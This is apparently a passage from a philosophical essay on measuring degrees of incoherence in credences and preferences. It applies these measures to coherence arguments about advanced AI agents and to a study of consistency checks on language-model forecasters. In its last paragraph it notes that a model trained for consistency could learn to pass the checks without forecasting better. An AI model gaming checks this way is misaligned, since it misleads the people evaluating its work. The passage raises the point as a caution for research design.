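Suppose Maya has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.79 in tails. She is almost coherent, and most people would say her credences are in better order than Joshua's. But if the coin lands heads, her Brier score is about 1.26 and his is 0.68. Neither accuracy-dominates the other, and Maya is not on Joshua's path to the nearest coherent credences, so the theorem does not rank them. No stronger theorem of the same kind could rank them either, because she is less accurate than he is if the coin lands heads.

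Molinari proves that a person's degree of incoherence, measured by the distance that belongs to a given accuracy measure, equals the largest improvement in accuracy that other credences would have guaranteed her. Joshua's squared distance from the even credences is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If he adopted them, his Brier score would fall by the same amount, from 0.68 to 0.5, however the coin landed. No other credences could guarantee him a larger improvement. The even credences would have the best expected score if the coin were fair, so no others can score better than them on both heads and tails. For Maya, the largest guaranteed improvement is only 0.00005.

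This result covers every pair of people with opinions on the same claims and does not require convexity. To get a general ranking from it, we need one more principle, which Molinari calls Graded Accuracy Dominance: a person who misses out on less guaranteed accuracy is in some sense epistemically better than one who misses out on more. He shows that the comparisons made by De Bona and Staffel's accuracy-based measures are all meaningful if and only if this principle is true.

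Molinari supports the principle with an analogy. Someone who turns down an option that is certain to be 90 units better seems to be a worse decision-maker than someone who turns down one that is certain to be 1 unit better, even if the second person happens to end up with less. He doesn't consider the analogy conclusive, but anyone who already accepts that a large sure loss of money is a worse fault than a small one has little reason to reject the principle, which is the same claim applied to accuracy.

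### Luck and new evidence

Babic objects that these rankings can depend on luck. He accepts the argument from sure loss but disputes the claim that approximate coherence is valuable for the sake of accuracy. He argues that if one person is less incoherent than another, and both respond diligently to the same evidence, their ranking should not reverse just because of how the evidence turned out. He calls this requirement comparative consistency.

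His counterexample has two agents, A and B, who are unsure of a coin's chance of landing tails, θ. Each agent's credences over the possible values of θ form a curve, which is coherent if the area under it is 1. A's curve is 1/(1 − θ) and B's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). They toss the coin once and, as Bayes' rule requires, multiply their curves by θ if it lands tails and by 1 − θ if it lands heads.

| | Area before the toss | Area after tails | Area after heads |
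|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| B | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

A starts out far more incoherent than B and stays that way if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, only A becomes perfectly coherent. Neither agent reasoned better in one case than in the other.

The example depends on leaving out the last step of ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the agent rescales her credences to sum to 1. Without that step, even a coherent agent can become incoherent. Say she has credence 0.5 that a coin is fair and 0.5 that it has two tails. After seeing it land tails, she would have 0.25 and 0.5. So some of the incoherence that Babic ranks comes from the updating method rather than the agents' original opinions.

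Babic replies that rescaling would erase the differences De Bona and Staffel want to measure, because everyone whose credences could be rescaled would end up equally coherent. Agents also can't always rescale before they start, because A's curve has infinite area and no finite factor would fix it. Statisticians often use starting curves like this, and whether the area is finite can depend on whether they describe the coin by its chance of tails or by the odds.

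De Bona and Staffel respond with a different updating rule, tolerant conditionalization, which applies to people's plans for what to believe if they learn something. A bookmaker can exploit a bad plan by making some bets before the person learns the evidence and others afterwards. Someone who is already incoherent faces a sure loss whatever she plans, but some plans increase it. Tolerant conditionalization requires a plan that doesn't increase the loss. In practice, this means finding coherent credences as close as possible to her own, measured by Manhattan distance, and conditionalizing those.

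They give the example of Jane and Clara, who both have credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. The first two should sum to 0.9, the credence in B, but they sum to 0.8, so each woman has a sure loss of 0.10. Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A if she learns B, which leaves her sure loss at 0.10. Clara plans to have credence 0.3 in A if she learns B, which raises her sure loss to 0.23. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 would have satisfied the rule.

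The ordinary formula can mislead an incoherent person here. Suppose Jane's credence in not-B were 0.2 instead of 0.1. The formula divides her credence in "A and B" by her credence in B, which gives 0.4/0.9 = 4/9, but only a planned credence of 0.5 would avoid adding to her sure loss.

Tolerant conditionalization answers part of Babic's objection. It assesses a plan before the evidence comes in, so the verdict on Jane and Clara does not depend on what they learn. Anyone who follows such a plan also ends up with coherent credences, so there is no ranking left to reverse. Babic is still partly right, because differences in incoherence among people who follow the rule disappear once they update. Differences in incoherence still matter for judging people before they learn anything, and for judging people whose plans are worse. De Bona and Staffel also work with finite lists of claims, so their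 rule does not directly cover A's infinite curve.

Under the rule, even someone who learns nothing new should move to coherent credences that are nearest to her own by Manhattan distance. For Joshua, these include every coherent pair with a credence in heads from 0.2 to 0.8, so he may go straight to the known chances. De Bona and Staffel don't treat the rule as strict. They say that someone who discovers which mistake made her incoherent should correct it, even if that breaks the rule.

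## What the result adds to coherence arguments about AI agents

Writers on AI risk have used sure losses to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Their argument is about expected utility, which is the average value an agent puts on an action's possible results, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. A common version runs as follows:

1. If an agent violates the axioms of expected utility theory, someone could offer it trades that it would accept and that would leave it worse off for certain.
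2. Capable AI will avoid such losses.
3. So capable AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

The usual axioms are four conditions on preferences. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in place of A. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, it prefers some gamble on A and C to B, and prefers B to another.

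*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends the argument with an example about pizza. Suppose someone prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. She has a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. She then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, which leaves her with her original slice and a penny less. Such a series of trades is called a money pump. Each trade is acceptable by the agent's own preferences, but together they are certain to leave the agent worse off.

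### From perfect agents to real ones

One objection is that every real system has limited computing resources and will violate the axioms somewhere. Even checking whether a long list of credences is coherent can take too much computing, and choosing the best action across every detailed way the world might be is harder still. So we seem to learn nothing about systems that people could build from a theorem about agents that never violate the axioms.

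Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that capable AI will be close to coherent. But Bayesians said the same about human thinkers, and they had trouble explaining why being close to coherent had any value. If an AI with a few faults were as badly off as one with many, we would have no reason to expect developers to remove some of the faults when they couldn't remove them all.

For credences, Staffel's result answers this objection. If developers can only halve a trading program's degree of incoherence, they still halve the largest guaranteed loss that a rival could impose on it at a given limit on stakes.

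This suggests a weaker version of the argument, in which capable AI faces pressure to become more coherent without ever becoming fully coherent. Grace (2021) defends a conclusion of this kind in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where she treats coherence arguments as descriptions of incentives that may or may not be strong enough to change a particular system. Grace doesn't use Staffel's work, so the link between them is an inference. The link matters because an incentive can move a system gradually only if the intermediate steps are worth taking, and Staffel shows that they can be for credences.

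### Faults in preferences

Staffel's measure applies to credences, but the AI argument also needs preferences that fit the axioms. An agent could have perfectly coherent credences and still prefer one pizza to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

Some violations of the axioms don't lead to a sure loss. Suppose an AI assistant is choosing a flat and has no preference between a quiet one and a central one. It isn't indifferent either, because taking €10 off the rent of one wouldn't make it prefer that one. Its preferences are therefore incomplete. It might swap the quiet flat for the central one, and then swap back when the quiet flat costs €10 more. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up worse off, paying €10 more for the flat it started with.

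The assistant can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap and keep the central flat. This rule never makes it act against a preference, because it doesn't prefer the more expensive quiet flat to the central one. So an agent that knows which trades are coming and remembers what it has refused can have incomplete preferences and still avoid the loss. An agent with incomplete preferences isn't an expected utility maximiser, so the first premise fails for this axiom.

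Continuity is also a problem for the premise. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk of some disaster, and just as much to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. That may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent gets a little safety for its penny.

### Exploiters and repairs

To exploit an incoherent AI, someone has to know its credences or preferences, have something to trade, and want to take advantage of it. How often this happens depends on which other agents the AI encounters. The essay *Agency and Coherence* contrasts an environment without other agents, where traps arise only at random, with a population of coherent agents who look for incoherent ones to exploit. Developers generally train machine learning models without other agents present, so according to the essay, the models should face less pressure toward coherence than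 they would among rivals.

Coherence also gives an AI only limited protection. It doesn't protect against lies, threats or a trader who knows more about the market, so developers who want to prevent losses may do better to teach the AI about finance. If no bookmaker is around, the quality of the AI's ordinary decisions matters more, and Konek objected that the size of the sure loss a bookmaker could impose doesn't measure that quality.

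Even if greater coherence would be beneficial, some process has to make the agent more coherent. Grace describes three possibilities. The agent might reform itself, its developers or a selection process might make it more coherent, or coherent agents might outcompete the others. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes that the upgrade was for. If the assistant prefers money to nothing and can notice the waste, it has a reason to change. If it can't, the user or the developer may have a reason to change it.

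Grace says nobody knows how strong these forces are. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. Company boards survive fierce competition while deciding by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every director is consistent. With three directors, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X.

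Self-reform can also lead to choices that the original AI would consider worse. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might design a successor with consistent preferences, which would have to lack at least one of these three. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to replace C with A, even though the original AI prefers C. Grace herself doubts that an incoherent agent must always want to reform by its own standards.

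For these reasons, Staffel's result supports only part of the second premise. It shows that an agent can reduce its exposure to sure loss in small steps, but not that anything will make an AI try to do so.

### What a coherent agent wants

Coherent credences don't determine an agent's goals. Two systems could assign the same probability to every claim, and one could use those probabilities to cure a disease and the other to spread it.

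Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, takes the point further by noting that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some set of values. A creature that lies on the ground twitching might value only that exact series of twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that coherence therefore does not logically require an agent to be goal-directed in any sense that rules out some behaviour. So coherence arguments can't show by themselves that advanced AI will seek power or resources.

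Grace accepts the logic but thinks it is more useful to ask which behaviour becomes more likely. An observer may be able to make sense of the twitching, but if it conflicts with the creature's other preferences, there is still pressure to change. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once the argument is over.

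Grace also expects an agent that becomes more coherent to keep roughly the same goals. If an agent will trade a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value one particular sequence of trades. It would then waste less and pursue much the same ends more effectively. This is plausible for a system that already cares about outcomes, and Grace presents it as a guess about typical cases. Training that scores an AI on results would also discourage it from trading in circles at a loss. But in that case, we should expect goal-directed behaviour mostly because of the training, and coherence only makes that behaviour more efficient.

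### Thorstad's three cars

So far, greater coherence has looked like an improvement, though not a guaranteed one. Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that bounded agents often have to give up some accuracy to become more coherent. He imagines someone buying a car who cares most about automatic transmission, then price, then safety. All three cars on offer are automatic.

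| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A simple rule is to choose by price and use safety only to break ties. A buyer who follows it has transitive preferences and always takes the cheapest car, however dangerous. A buyer with a better rule ignores price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of up to one star. Offered all three cars, she would rule out A as too expensive and choose B over C, paying $800 more for an extra 1.5 stars.

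In pairwise choices, though, the better rule leads to a cycle. A costs only $400 more than B, so she goes by safety and picks A. B costs $800 more than C, so she again goes by safety and picks B. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so between those two she goes by price and picks C.

Suppose she has ordered C, and a dealer charges her for changing the order. She will pay $199 to switch to B, because even with the fee, B costs only $999 more than C, which is still too small a difference to count. For the same reason, she will pay $599 to switch from B to A. She will then pay $200 to switch back to C, which still saves her $1,000. She is then back to her original order and has lost $998 in fees.

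If she ignored only price differences under $500, the dealer could still lead her round the circle, but he would have to give her $301 to take B. He could then charge $99 for A and $700 for C, so she would lose $498. In this example, a smaller fault in preferences also means a smaller loss per round, much as Staffel found for credences. But the dealer can repeat the trick, so her total loss has no limit unless something restricts the number of rounds, much as the cap on stakes limits losses on bets. Adjusting the threshold can bring the loss to zero only by restoring the rule that buys the one-star car.

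Thorstad finds the same pattern in judgments. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by going through a list of clues, such as whether each has an airport, starting with the most reliable. She could stop at the first clue that favours one city, or wait until one city is two clues ahead. Waiting makes a single odd clue less likely to mislead her. But it can also lead her to judge that A is larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. Stopping at the first clue never leads to such a cycle.

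He thinks such cases are common because complex thinkers have to ration their effort. They use different information and methods on different occasions, and the results may conflict. This may explain why researchers find fewer incoherent choices among many animals than among humans, and no convincing cases among plants. If he is right, making an AI more capable could make it less coherent. He claims the tradeoff is frequent but not universal, and his examples don't show how often it happens.

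This is consistent with the theorem that moving credences straight toward the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate, because the theorem is about sets of credences, while Thorstad compares the methods that produce them. Suppose one method always gives credence 0.5 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. Another gives 0.9 to one of the two and 0.3 to the other, and the one given 0.9 is true 80% of the time. The first method is coherent and has a Brier score of 0.5. The second allows a sure loss of 0.20, but its expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.30 = 0.34, which is better.

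As the theorem implies, changing the second method's credences to 0.8 and 0.2 would improve them whichever claim was true, and would lower the expected score to 0.32. This correction is easy to calculate for two claims, but for thousands of connected claims it may take so much computation that a bounded agent does better to gather evidence instead. So Staffel can be right that the corrected credences are better even if Thorstad is right that no feasible method produces them.

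### Incoherence in language models

Whether more coherent AI systems are also more accurate is partly an empirical question. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested it on eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They built groups of logically related questions from 242 questions on forecasting sites and 1,000 they had generated from news articles, all with known answers. They asked the models each question separately and checked the answers against ten rules of probability.

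They scored each violation by the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. Staffel also measures a fault by its sure loss, although they don't use her work and their betting scheme is different. Their imaginary market pays a trader according to how much the trader improves the forecasts' logarithmic score, so the largest guaranteed profit is also the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy on that score. Molinari's measure of incoherence gives the same quantity.

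For probabilities x for a claim and y for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

The score is about 0.010 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. The two pairs are equally incoherent by Manhattan distance, since each sum is 0.1 away from 1. Paleka and colleagues wanted a measure that gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. They counted a check as failed at a score of 0.01, which is roughly the first pair's score.

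The table gives the correlation between the models' scores on several checks and their Brier scores on questions with known answers. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last two columns show how often o1-mini failed.

| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
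| A claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of one claim | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| A claim and something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | – | – |

Overall, the more consistent forecasters were more accurate, though the negation check had a negative correlation on the news questions. This is some evidence against a strong tradeoff between consistency and accuracy across these models. But the set of models was small, and better models may be better at both tasks, since error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The models are from 2024, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

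A second experiment tested whether making a model more consistent would improve its forecasts. For each question, a program asked GPT-4o-mini some related questions, found the consistent probabilities that a trader would use to exploit its answers, and returned the corrected probability for the original question. The corrections made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

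Staffel's guarantee is compatible with this result because it applies to the total score for a set of credences, not to each one. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and the program corrects these to 0.45 and 0.55. If the claim is true, the total Brier score improves from 0.61 to 0.605. But the program returns only the forecast for the claim itself, and that forecast's score gets worse, from 0.25 to 0.3025. Correcting each question separately also doesn't make all the answers consistent. If a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three wordings of the same question, averaging the first with the second and the second with the third gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

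Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting better. A model that gave every question a probability of 0.5 would always pass the first two checks in the table.
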